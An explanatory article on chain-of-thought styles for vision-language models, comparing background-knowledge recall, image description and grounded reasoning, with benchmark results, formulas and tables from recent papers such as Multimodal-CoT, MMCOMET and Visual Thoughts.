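# Chain-of-thought styles for vision-language models: background knowledge, visual description and grounded reasoning

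## How a vision-language model answers a question, and three ways it can reason

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. When asked how many bicycles are in a street photograph, it can reply with just the number or write intermediate steps first. These steps are called a chain of thought, and a reply without them is called a direct answer.

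Chains of thought about images differ in what they start from. In the background-knowledge style, the chain first states facts or principles that the image does not show, then applies them. In the visual-description style, it first describes the relevant content of the image in words or a structured list, then reasons from that description. For charts and documents, this usually means transcribing text and values before calculating. In grounded reasoning, the steps include the locations of the image regions they rely on, given as points or bounding boxes (rectangles defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners). This three-way division is for convenience, as the literature uses many names and some of them apply to more than one style.

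### From pixels to text

Most current vision-language models share a design, which *LRCP* (2026), a paper on running them more efficiently, divides into a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder splits the image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model uses for text tokens (words and word fragments). The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens in one sequence.

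In a small example from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open-weight model family, the resized image measures 96 by 192 pixels, which makes 72 patches of 16 by 16. The encoder processes all 72 and then pools each three-by-three block into one, so the language model gets 8 visual tokens. Images ordinarily produce more tokens than this. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and passes on 576 tokens. InternVL3.5 starts from 448 by 448 pixels but passes on only 256 tokens because it merges each two-by-two block, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, merges blocks in the same way, and its number of tokens varies with image size, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

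Answering a question usually takes only a fraction of these tokens. In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete 80% of the visual tokens after the fifth layer of the network. The models kept 90–96% of their accuracy on two benchmarks, one of charts and one of text in photographs, partly because the remaining tokens had already absorbed information from their neighbours by that layer.

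Tokens exchange information through attention, an operation in which each position draws on other positions in the sequence. The same paper explains that in Gemma 3, the tokens of an image can all attend to one another but not to a question that comes after the image. The model therefore encodes the image the same way whatever the question, and the text positions that follow must pick out the relevant information. In the related T5Gemma 2, however, visual tokens can attend to the question.

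To reply, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. With V for the visual tokens, T for the text of the request and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(y₁ … y_L | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × … × p(y_L | V, T, y₁ … y_{L−1})

V stays fixed during generation. Each factor adds one token from a text vocabulary, so every intermediate step is text, including bounding boxes, which the model writes out in digits. When the model refers back to the image while reasoning, it attends to the same vectors again, so it can't recover details that the encoder lost.

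Text remains the default for reasoning, but there are exceptions. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) lists systems that call tools to manipulate the image (for instance, to crop and enlarge a part), models that generate new images as they reason, and models that do some of their reasoning in internal vectors without writing it down. It ranks the image-generating models below good text-only chains on understanding tasks.

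### Direct answers and chains of thought

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared the two ways of answering on twelve kinds of task. Their notation for a direct answer is

a = M(I, p_d, q)

and for a chain of thought

(r, a) = M(I, p_c, q).

M is the model, I the image or images, q the question, a the answer, and r the extra output, which is the chain of thought. The direct instruction p_d can be "Please generate the answer directly", while p_c is an instruction to write the reasoning first, as an internal monologue, and then the final answer. The comparison is fair because only the instruction changes between the two.

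The order of r and a matters because the model generates text from left to right, so all of r is part of its input by the time it produces a. The model can use a correct count in r, but it can also use a wrong one, and on some tasks chains lower accuracy. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot affect it. In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one of their models to give the answer first and the explanation second. They call this a chain of thought, but in the terms used here the model answers directly and then adds an explanation.

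### One question in three styles

Suppose a photograph, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, shows two lit candles on a table, each under an upturned glass jar. The jar on the left is much the larger. The question is which candle will go out first, and a direct answer would be "the right one". A chain in the background-knowledge style might read:

> A flame uses up oxygen, and a closed jar lets no fresh air in. The less air the jar holds, the sooner the flame dies. The jar on the right is the smaller one. Answer: the right candle.

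In the visual-description style:

> Two lit candles of about the same height stand on a wooden table. A tall, wide jar covers the left candle, and a short, narrow jar covers the right candle. Both jars sit flat on the table. The right candle has less air, so it will go out sooner. Answer: the right candle.

And as grounded reasoning:

> The left candle [140, 300, 180, 435] is inside a jar [60, 80, 260, 440]. The right candle [435, 300, 475, 435] is inside a jar [400, 240, 510, 440]. The right jar is narrower and shorter, so its air runs out first. Answer: the right candle.

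All three reach the answer, but they give a reader different things to check. The first explains the physics in detail and describes the picture in only one sentence, so if the model had mixed up the jars, a reader would have little evidence of how. The second describes the picture in detail, including an irrelevant wooden table, and explains the physics only briefly. The numbers in the third are the pixel positions of each object's left, top, right and bottom edges. The right jar measures 110 by 200 and the left one 200 by 360, and a reader can draw the boxes over the photograph to check whether they fit.

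A model can combine the styles. The grounded chain above already relies on an unstated principle about air, and a longer chain could describe the scene, state the principle and mark the jars with bounding boxes.

Other researchers classify chains differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, distinguish only two modes, text-based and visually-grounded, so the first two candle chains would count as the same mode. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Thoughts*, sort chains by whether they contain only text or also images. Within the text-only group, they separate plain captions from scene graphs, which are structured lists of objects and their relations. For them, "grounding" is an operation that a vision tool performs on the picture, whereas for Li and colleagues it means coordinates in the text. Results on grounding from two papers may therefore concern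 different things.

### Getting a model to use a style

The simplest way to get a particular style of reasoning is to prompt for it. Cheng and colleagues got their visual descriptions by prompting models for a caption or a scene graph before any reasoning. But this works only if the model can comply. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a small open model, to reason first and then say how many food items a bar chart showed. In five sampled replies, the model declined to answer once, answered before explaining three times, and described the chart without answering once. Fine-tuning on only 450 examples of the right format fixed this, and accuracy with the step-by-step prompt on ChartQA, a benchmark of chart questions, rose from 52.8% to 71.2%. The reasoning was still poor, and only 3 of 32 sampled chains for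 the food question reached the correct number.

Prompt wording also affects direct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 200 ChartQA questions. It scored 2.7% when the prompt contained only the question, and 80.3% when the prompt also ruled out full sentences, units and percent signs. GPT-4o presumably read the charts equally well both times, but the scoring required a bare value. A comparison of two styles can therefore easily end up measuring differences in the prompts instead.

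Supervised fine-tuning goes further and trains the model to reproduce written rationales. These are scarce because people who annotate images rarely write down their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write rationales from the image, the question and a reference answer, and discarded those whose conclusion differed from the reference. That left 193,000 rationales, typically about 100 tokens long, compared with fewer than five for a direct answer. At least for a model of that size, training on short answers alone did little to improve step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on ChartQA when the model reasoned step by step rose only from 71.2% to 71.8%, while training on rationales alone raised it to 82.2%.

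Larger projects build on the same idea. The Qwen3-VL team released separate "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants, and fine-tuned the thinking ones on long chains of thought. The team removed mathematics problems from that data if one of its models could solve them without the image, since those problems could reward a model for ignoring the image. Gemma 4 keeps both behaviours in one model, and a marker in the system instruction switches thinking on.

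Reinforcement learning needs only questions with checkable answers, not example chains. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, say eight. A rule gives each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, usually alongside a reward for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempts score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in incorrect attempts less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their correctness scores are identical and give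 the model nothing to learn from.

The correctness score does not depend on the chain's reasoning or style, so a lucky guess after a misread image scores as high as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their model on equal parts text-based and grounded chains before applying reinforcement learning, because the model had to be able to produce both formats before any reward could favour one.

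### What the test questions look like

ScienceQA, which Lu and colleagues assembled from elementary and high school curricula, is the standard benchmark for science diagrams. It has 21,208 multiple-choice questions, and just under half include an image. In one, a baby's hand opens a cabinet door, and the question is whether the force on the door is a push or a pull. Most questions come with a "lecture" of general knowledge (a force is a push or a pull, and each has a direction) and an explanation of the specific case (the force points toward the baby's hand, so it is a pull). Together, the lecture and explanation are close to a template for the background-knowledge style.

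Questions about charts and documents depend mostly on reading. The question about the bar chart of food items comes from ChartQA. DocVQA asks about scanned pages, and the answer is usually written on the page, such as the date on a letter. TextVQA asks about text in everyday photographs. Jin and colleagues, who pool it with a second reading benchmark, give the example "what letter is on the hat?"

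*ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems score about 98% on the original DocVQA, which leaves little room to measure improvement, and offers a harder successor. In one of its questions, the reader must start at stand 30 on an old fairground map, walk north along the main avenue and name the last stand on the way. Answering requires finding the stand, working out which way is north, following the avenue and looking up a number in the legend. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 both got it wrong. In the spring 2026 competition, the best single model with no added tools scored 37.5%, and the winning entry, an ensemble of several agents, scored 60%.

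General questions about photographs are of two kinds. GQA tests relational and logical reasoning over real-world images, according to *Analyzing Diffusion and Autoregressive Vision Language Models in Multimodal Embedding Space* (2026). A question of this kind might be whether the cup left of the laptop is the same colour as the plate. A-OKVQA also requires knowledge from outside the picture. In one item, the photograph shows tennis players and the question is to name "a famous man associated with this sport", with John McEnroe among four options. The answer keys contain some errors. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a photograph of a dentist's sign for which the key said that the doctor works on the heart.

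Finally, V* and HR-Bench test small details in large images, and *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) uses both to test models that work with image tools. V* has questions about attributes and relative position, for example what colour the umbrella by the fountain is in a photograph of a whole square. HR-Bench comes in 4K and 8K versions. These details are hard to make out because resizing can leave them much smaller than one image patch. When LLaVA-1.5 resizes a 4,000-pixel photograph, an umbrella 40 pixels wide shrinks to about 3 pixels, while each patch is 14 pixels wide.

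## Recalling background knowledge before answering

In the background-knowledge style, the model may recall a definition, a physical law or a fact about the kind of object pictured. With k for this knowledge and r for the steps that apply it to the image, the model generates

(k, r, a) = M(I, p, q)

in that order, and k comes from the model's own parameters. A retrieval system instead looks k up in a document collection or database and adds it to the input, so the model only has to produce a = M(I, p, q, k). Retrieved text may not suit the question, but the model doesn't need to have learned it. A model that adds k only after a is explaining its answer, not using this style.

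Models often recall background knowledge in ordinary reasoning chains without being asked to. For *SciVerse*, a benchmark of physics, chemistry and biology problems, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models only to reason step by step, then sorted the steps into knowledge review (quoting a law, say) and logical deduction. Recall can also be prompted. In *GeoSense*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) required models to identify the geometric principles that each problem needs and apply them.

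### Lectures and explanations in ScienceQA

In ScienceQA, the lecture corresponds to k and the explanation to r. Lectures accompany 83.9% of the questions and average 125 words, while explanations accompany 90.5% and average 48 words. The dataset has only 261 different lectures, so each is used for about 68 questions, and a model fine-tuned on the dataset has fairly few principles to memorise.

Lu and colleagues measured how lectures and explanations affected the accuracy of two language models, which received captions in place of the images. GPT-3, with two worked examples in its prompt, scored 73.97% when the examples gave only answers and 75.17% when they included lectures and explanations. UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned on the training questions, rose from 70.12% to 74.11%. Both models wrote the answer first, so UnifiedQA presumably gained from the extra training material and GPT-3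 from the fuller examples in its prompt.

GPT-3 was less accurate when it wrote the lecture before the answer. On 1,000 test questions, it scored 73.6% with the answer first, 60.6% with the lecture first and 55.4% with both the lecture and explanation first. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to long outputs that stop, or hit the length limit, before reaching an answer. If so, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of recall itself.

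They also put the dataset's own lecture into the input, so GPT-3 didn't have to recall it. Accuracy was 73.59%, no better than without the lecture. Adding the dataset's explanation as well raised accuracy to 94.13%, but an explanation can come close to stating the answer. One about magnets ends "So, these magnets will attract each other." The lecture result is more informative, since it suggests that GPT-3 either already knew the general principles or couldn't apply them to the question.

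### Multimodal-CoT: a rationale from one model, an answer from another

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why putting the rationale first lowered accuracy. (This is a different group from the one that fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT on GPT-4o's rationales.) They first fine-tuned a text-only model of about 200 million parameters on ScienceQA. It scored 81.63% when it answered directly and 69.32% when it wrote the rationale first. All its outputs were under 400 tokens, and the limit was 512, so the length limit did not cause this drop.

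Accuracy fell almost as far, to 69.68%, when the model wrote the rationale after the answer, so the rationale could not have caused a wrong answer. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from training one small model to produce both a long text and a short answer.

Splitting the job between two models brought accuracy back up to 78.57%, still below the accuracy of answering directly. The rationales scored 90.73 out of 100 on the usual measure, which is how closely their word sequences overlap with the reference texts, but one wrong word can ruin a rationale. In a question about two magnets with unlike poles facing each other, the model wrote that two south poles were closest, added correctly that like poles repel, and chose "repel". The model had no image and had made up the poles. Such invented details appeared in 56% of 50 sampled errors.

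The full system, Multimodal-CoT, gives the image to both models:

1. A text encoder turns the question, its context and the answer options into one vector per token, H_text. An image encoder produces 145 patch vectors, and a learned matrix converts them to the same length as the text vectors.
2. Each text token collects information from the patches through attention: H_image = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The text vectors serve as Q, the patch vectors serve as both K and V, and d is the vector length. This gives one image-derived vector per text token.
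3. A gate mixes the two sets of vectors: λ = sigmoid(W₁H_text + W₂H_image), and H = (1 − λ)H_text + λH_image. W₁ and W₂ are learned, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Where it is close to 0, the text vector stays almost unchanged.
4. A decoder writes the rationale from H.
5. A second model of the same design, trained separately, receives the original text with the rationale appended. It mixes in the image again and writes the answer.

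The second model trains on the dataset's correct rationales but uses the first model's rationales at test time. Training therefore does little to teach it to check a rationale against the picture, so the first model's errors can easily lead to wrong answers.

Adding image features raised the rationales' overlap with the references to 93.46 and accuracy from 78.57% to 85.31%. The features corrected 60.7% of the errors that came from invented details, including the one about the magnets. Captions raised accuracy only to 79.37%. The gain from image features measures the value of seeing the image. A model that had those features but answered directly scored 82.62%, so writing the rationale first added 2.7 points. In a larger version with 738 million parameters, dropping the two-stage design lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, from 90.45% to 84.56%.

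Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 of the finished system's errors. They classed 80% as commonsense mistakes, but this category includes misreading maps and miscounting objects, so many of these may be errors in visual perception. Another 14% involved contradictions in the reasoning. In the last 6%, the answer was wrong although the rationale was correct or empty.

### The same framework on photographs and charts

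A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs that need outside knowledge, also includes human rationales, but they differ considerably from ScienceQA's. In one item, a man stands by some bags at a roadside, and the question is whether he is waiting for a skateboarder, a train, a delivery or a cab. One annotator ruled out the train because it would not be on the street, and the delivery because the man would not have luggage for that. Another wrote only that the man seems to be waiting for a paid ride. These rationales mix observations with a few everyday expectations that no general lecture would cover.

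Multimodal-CoT scored 50.57% on A-OKVQA, against 47.86% for a language-only baseline. Some of that difference may come from Multimodal-CoT's use of image features rather than its rationale.

*Cross Domain Evaluation of Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Tiwari, Maheshwari and Agarwal, 2025) then adapted the framework to three datasets. Accuracy was 32.00% on A-OKVQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It was 21.31% on OK-VQA, whose open-ended questions about photographs require outside knowledge, and 14.30% on ChartQA. The original had reached 90.45% on ScienceQA.

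They explain that the image encoder had learned from natural scenes and handled the thin lines and small labels of charts poorly, and that the language model had no training in arithmetic. They add that OK-VQA often asks for facts that the model lacks and cannot look up, and that the rationales on A-OKVQA were wordy and inaccurate.

The test was weak, though. For ChartQA, Tiwari and colleagues trained on a CPU for one pass through the data, using questions they had generated automatically from the charts' tables. ChartQA has no rationales, so they filled those fields with "N/A", which left the first stage nothing to learn. For A-OKVQA, they stored one vector per image instead of the original's 145 and attached it to the text without the gate. They report no direct-answer baseline on any of the three datasets, so their results can't show whether the rationale stage helped or hurt. The results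 do show that the method needs a good supply of training rationales, which most datasets, unlike ScienceQA, don't have.

### What has to be true for recall to help

The argument for recalling knowledge first depends on three independent premises: the model has learned the needed fact, writing the fact down makes it easier to use, and the model has read the image correctly.

Models often fail to recall the knowledge that expert questions require. In *VisualPuzzles*, Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the knowledge needed for 50 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, and for 50 visual puzzles chosen to need little knowledge. Models were then tested on each item. If a problem depended on two physical laws, for example, the model had to explain both. The MMMU questions needed 3.9 items on average and the puzzles 1.1. Most models got under 60% of the MMMU items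 right, and only the largest approached 80%, while many exceeded 90% on the puzzle items. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones presumably know more.

Across the open models, knowledge accuracy correlated with overall accuracy at 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on the puzzles. This fits the idea that missing facts cause errors on MMMU, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it, because larger models tend to have both more knowledge and better reasoning.

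Song and colleagues also examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's long chains. Exploring alternative lines of reasoning and rechecking earlier steps were associated with correct answers on MMMU, but not significantly with accuracy on the puzzles. The researchers suggest that this behaviour helps the model retrieve relevant facts on MMMU. If so, recall may take several attempts, and a chain lets the model make them.

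A model can also contain a fact but have trouble recalling it from a picture. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares vision-language models with the text-only models they are built on, using a pool of 15,000 questions such as who invented the thing shown. It includes only cases where the vision-language model correctly identified what the picture shows, and it gives the text-only model equivalent information. The vision-language models are still worse at recalling facts.

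#### One fact or several steps

To answer who invented an object in an image, a model has to identify the object and recall one fact. A useful chain of thought would only name the object and then state the fact. Writing the name might help because the rest is then an ordinary text question. Further steps add nothing useful and give the model more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

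Physics problems also require calculation. In one SciVerse example, a 10-kilogram box slides down a slope with a friction coefficient of 0.1, and the model must find the force of friction. It has to recall that friction is the coefficient times the normal force, read the slope's angle from the diagram, work out the normal force and multiply. At 30 degrees, the normal force is 10 × 9.8 × cos 30°, or about 85 newtons, and friction is about 8.5 newtons. The chain holds these intermediate results as well as the principle, which may help explain why chains have opposite effects on science questions and knowledge-based ones. Recalling the right principle doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a model that misreads the angle as 60 degrees can apply the same rule correctly and get 4.9 newtons.

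#### Does stating the principle help?

Researchers can test the second premise by putting correct background knowledge in the input. If this doesn't help, the model is unlikely to gain much by writing the same knowledge itself.

Guo and colleagues prepared three versions of each of their 1,147 problems. One had no background knowledge, one named the relevant laws, and one also explained those laws and how to apply them. GPT-4o, answering directly, scored between 55.0% and 55.3% on all three. Weaker models gained more. ShareGPT4V, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 36.3% with the full explanation and as low as 32.3% on the other versions. This would be expected if GPT-4o already had the knowledge and ShareGPT4V lacked some of it.

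When the models reasoned step by step on these three versions, 78–85% of GPT-4o's knowledge-review steps were correct, compared with 55–57% of its deductions. GPT-4o also judged the steps, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the gap is wide. Recalling the relevant law seems to be easier for a strong model than making correct deductions.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in school exams. In *MDK12-Bench*, they linked exam questions to a catalogue of 6,225 "knowledge points" and gave models the relevant ones. Accuracy rose by 7% on easy exams but only 2% on hard ones, and they concluded that reasoning is what limits models on the harder questions. More than half of the questions in the full benchmark have no image, so this result is partly about text-only questions.

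*Aligning Vision to Language* (2025) reports a more favourable result on ScienceQA. The language model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 74.72% to 80.57% accuracy when given facts from a knowledge graph, a store of entities and the relations between them, built here from both text and images. The gain was 8.1 points on questions with no accompanying text or image and 4.3 points on questions with an image. GPT-3 gained nothing from the correct lecture on the same benchmark, so facts about particular things may be more useful to a model than general principles, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

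#### A correct principle on a misread diagram

Geometry offers the clearest test of the third premise, because choosing a theorem and fitting it to the figure are separate skills. Suppose A and B lie on a circle with centre O, angle AOB is 80 degrees, and D lies on the short arc between A and B. Asked for angle ADB, a model may correctly recall that an angle on the circle is half the central angle standing on the same arc, then halve 80 and answer 40 degrees. But angle ADB stands on the long arc, which measures 280 degrees, so the answer is 140 degrees. Restating the theorem won't reveal the mistake, because the model has misjudged where D lies.

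GeoSense scores the two skills separately on 1,789 problems. The identification score is the share of required principles that appear in the response. The application score covers only the principles that do appear, and compares the key elements in the response, m̂, with those in the reference, m:

application = 2|m̂ ∩ m| / (|m̂| + |m|)

In the circle example, the reference elements might be the angle ADB, the 280-degree arc and the result of 140 degrees. The model gets the first right and the other two wrong. It therefore scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33, for application, although it scores 1 for identification.

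GPT-4o averaged 64.4 for identifying principles and 45.3 for applying them. All the models were told to state their principles, so telling a model to recall them doesn't ensure that it uses them correctly. The application score is a rough guide, however. Gemini 2.0 scored only 49.7 on it but got 74.1% of final answers right, so a response can evidently omit or reword some of the expected elements and still reach the correct answer. Xu and colleagues also give an example in which Qwen2-VL-7B failed because it did not identify the right principle.

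SciVerse allows a rough comparison of the two difficulties. Withholding the background knowledge from GPT-4o changed its accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. When the whole question was printed inside the image, its accuracy was 50.2%, about five points lower than when the question was given as text.

### When added knowledge misleads

Background facts can be true and still mislead a model. Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMCOMET* with a large collection of everyday facts about objects, events and people's intentions. In one condition, they retrieved facts stored only as text. In another, they used MMCOMET, which attaches representative images to about 989,000 of these facts so that retrieval can take visual similarity into account. The models then had to choose the best rationale for questions such as what a person in the picture will do next.

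The text-only facts lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter version from 65.3% to 62.7%, while the image-matched facts raised it to 66.4%. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 72.1% to 71.1% with text-only facts but rose to 72.4% with image-matched ones. InternVL3-38B gained from both, but more from the image-matched facts.

Uncertain cases suffered most. Kim and colleagues define ambiguity as

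1 − (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives its two favourite options when it has no added knowledge. If these are 0.45 and 0.40, ambiguity is 0.95, and if they are 0.90 and 0.05, it is 0.15. Text-only facts did more damage as ambiguity rose. This makes sense, since a loosely related fact can tip a close decision much more easily than a clear one.

One of their successes shows how this might happen. Asked whether the people in a photograph will board a bus, a model with no added knowledge answered that no one was boarding. When given the phrase "getting from one location to another", the model correctly answered yes. But the phrase applies equally to a bus that nobody is about to board, and in that case it could push the model towards the wrong answer.

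In the condition closest to the background-knowledge style, Kim and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model generate its own commonsense phrases about each image and added them to the prompt. Across all the tasks compared, these phrases gave worse results than facts from either collection. The comparison used only 100 samples per task. It was also only partly a test of recall, because the phrases tended to be general descriptions of the scene. A stronger model asked for a specific principle might do better.

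Human approval does not guarantee that a fact is useful either. Annotators rated the image-matched facts 2.9 out of 4 for helpfulness on average, and judged them helpful even in cases where they did not improve the automatic scores.

Using every available kind of knowledge on every question also backfired. On MMStar, a benchmark that mixes perception, logic and mathematics, it lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. Kim and colleagues then trained a router, a component that estimates for each question whether a given kind of knowledge will help and can choose to add none:

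| Model | No added knowledge | All knowledge | With router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 8B | 64.6% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| LLaVA 34B | 50.6% | 47.2% | 50.8% |

Adding all the knowledge helped on some types of question and hurt on others, which is not visible in the averages. It raised LLaVA 34B's accuracy on logical reasoning from 42.7% to 47.1%, but lowered it from 63.6% to 60.2% on questions about the general content of an image. With the router, the model reached 50.0% on logical reasoning and returned to 63.6% on general content. On the questions about people's actions and intentions, the router's best gain over adding no knowledge was only 0.1 points.

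## Describing the image before answering

A recalled principle adds something that the picture doesn't show. An accurate description adds nothing that the picture lacks, so it can help only by making visual information easier to use. With d for the description, a chain in the visual-description style has the form

(d, r, a) = M(I, p, q)

It can do this in a single reply or in two passes, with the description from the first pass as part of the input to the second. The second pass then takes one of two forms:

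(r, a) = M(I, p, q, d) or (r, a) = M(p, q, d)

In the first form the model still has the image, and in the second it has only the description. In some tests, open models are much more accurate with only the description, even though having the image lets them go back to it for anything the description left out.

### Captions, question-specific descriptions and scene graphs

The usefulness of a description depends largely on whether the model knew the question when writing it. For the photograph of two candles under glass jars, a general caption might be:

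> Two lit candles stand under glass jars on a wooden table.

This is accurate, but nobody could work out from it which candle will go out first. A question-specific description would include the sizes of the jars:

> The left candle is under a tall, wide jar. The right candle is under a short, narrow one.

A scene graph can also record the objects' attributes, and models often write it in JSON, a text format for structured data:

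> {"objects": {"left jar": ["tall", "wide"], "right jar": ["short", "narrow"]}, "relations": [["left jar", "covers", "left candle"], ["right jar", "covers", "right candle"]]}

The prompts for these descriptions are short. In *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023) used "A photo of" to begin a general caption and "Describe the image according to the following question" to get a question-specific one. They then put the caption before the question, labelled "Context:".

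In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked for a description and an answer in a single prompt: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer." They called this "description then decision".

*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses two prompts. The first contains the image, the question and an instruction to write a scene graph in JSON. The second adds the finished graph and the instruction "Use the image and scene graph as context and answer the following question".

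Developers later trained models to describe the image routinely. *LLaVA-CoT* (2024) made a caption one stage of the model's written response. *Visionary-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. The caption should cover objects, numbers, text and spatial relations. *SceneAlign* (2026) generates training rationales from scene graphs, using a prompt that forbids any mention of the graph so that the rationales read like ordinary reasoning about the picture.

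### What early prompting experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested the "description then decision" method on Winoground, a set of 400 examples with two images and two captions each. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "the coffee is poured before it is ground" and "it is ground before the coffee is poured". To earn the text score for an example, a model must choose the right caption for each image, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The image score requires choosing the right image for each caption, and the group score requires both.

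With the description step, the text score of GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, rose from 69.25% to 75.25%. Its image score rose from 46.25% to 68.75%, and its group score from 39.25% to 58.75%. The image score may have risen most because it requires comparing two pictures, which is easier once each has a written description. The text scores of two weaker models also rose, LLaVA's from 25.0% to 33.5% and InstructBLIP's from 17.5% to 31.5%.

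The baseline here was a direct answer, so some of the gain could come from step-by-step reasoning of any kind. Mitra and colleagues included a prompt that said only "Let's think step-by-step":

| Model and benchmark | Direct | Step by step | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, SEED-Bench images | 68.2% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Winoground group score | 17.3% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
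| LLaVA-1.5-13B, WHOOPS! | 47.3% | 46.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4V, SEED-Bench images | 69.1% | 72.5% | 74.0% |

SEED-Bench contains general questions about perception and reasoning, and WHOOPS! uses images that defy common sense. The scene graph clearly helped LLaVA in a way that ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't, but for GPT-4V on SEED-Bench, ordinary reasoning accounted for most of the gain.

Mitra and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5-13B write captions in place of graphs. On seven SEED-Bench question types, the model averaged 69.9% with no description, 70.7% with captions and 72.1% with graphs. Captions did slightly better than graphs on spatial relations (55.3% against 54.5%), even though a graph lists relations explicitly. Graphs of about 256 tokens worked best, but accuracy fell only slightly at other lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B gained essentially nothing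 from its own graphs.

Awal and colleagues gave models both the image and captions written by separate captioning models. Question-specific captions raised accuracy in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but general captions often lowered it. The largest BLIP-2 model, for example, scored 45.3% on GQA with no caption, 42.8% with a detailed general caption and 47.0% with a question-specific one. On another benchmark, VQAv2, captions helped the same model considerably on questions about colour and counting but slightly hurt it on "why" and yes/no questions.

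Captions from another model can contain details that the answering model missed, so these gains come partly from using a second model. The same is true of *EgoExo-Next* (2026), where adding captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B and corrected by human reviewers helped models choose between candidate images.

### Visual Thoughts: four ways to restate an image

In *Visual Thoughts*, Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of text with two kinds of image. The model being tested wrote the texts, which were question-specific captions and scene graphs. One kind of image was the original, edited by vision tools that marked objects, segmented them or estimated depth. The other was a new picture that DALL-E 3 generated from the model's prompt. In every case, the model first produced or requested the text or image, then used it to reason in a second pass.

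The tests covered nine types of task. MMVP tests broad perception, such as identifying the main object. The position and attribute questions of V* counted separately. M³CoT contributed physical, social and temporal commonsense questions. CoMT contributed tasks that involve deleting, selecting or updating visual content. The average accuracy over all nine, and the average number of tokens generated, were:

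| Added material | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Text tokens | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.36% | 56.11% | 48.55% | 56.83% | not given | not given |
| Caption | 38.58% | 59.83% | 56.55% | 61.64% | 139 | 0 |
| Scene graph | 39.50% | 60.41% | 55.60% | 61.42% | 364 | 0 |
| Edited image | 40.10% | 60.03% | 58.33% | 63.80% | 92 | 1,113 |
| Generated image | 42.27% | 58.06% | 57.73% | 62.40% | 89 | 393 |

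All four forms improved the average for every model, but they helped with different things. Averaged over the four models, the results by benchmark were:

| Benchmark | None | Caption | Scene graph | Edited image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 65.5% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 66.3% |
| V*, position | 49.3% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| V*, attributes | 47.4% | 58.3% | 56.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
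| M³CoT | 69.6% | 73.4% | 73.3% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| CoMT | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.5% | 31.0% | 32.3% |

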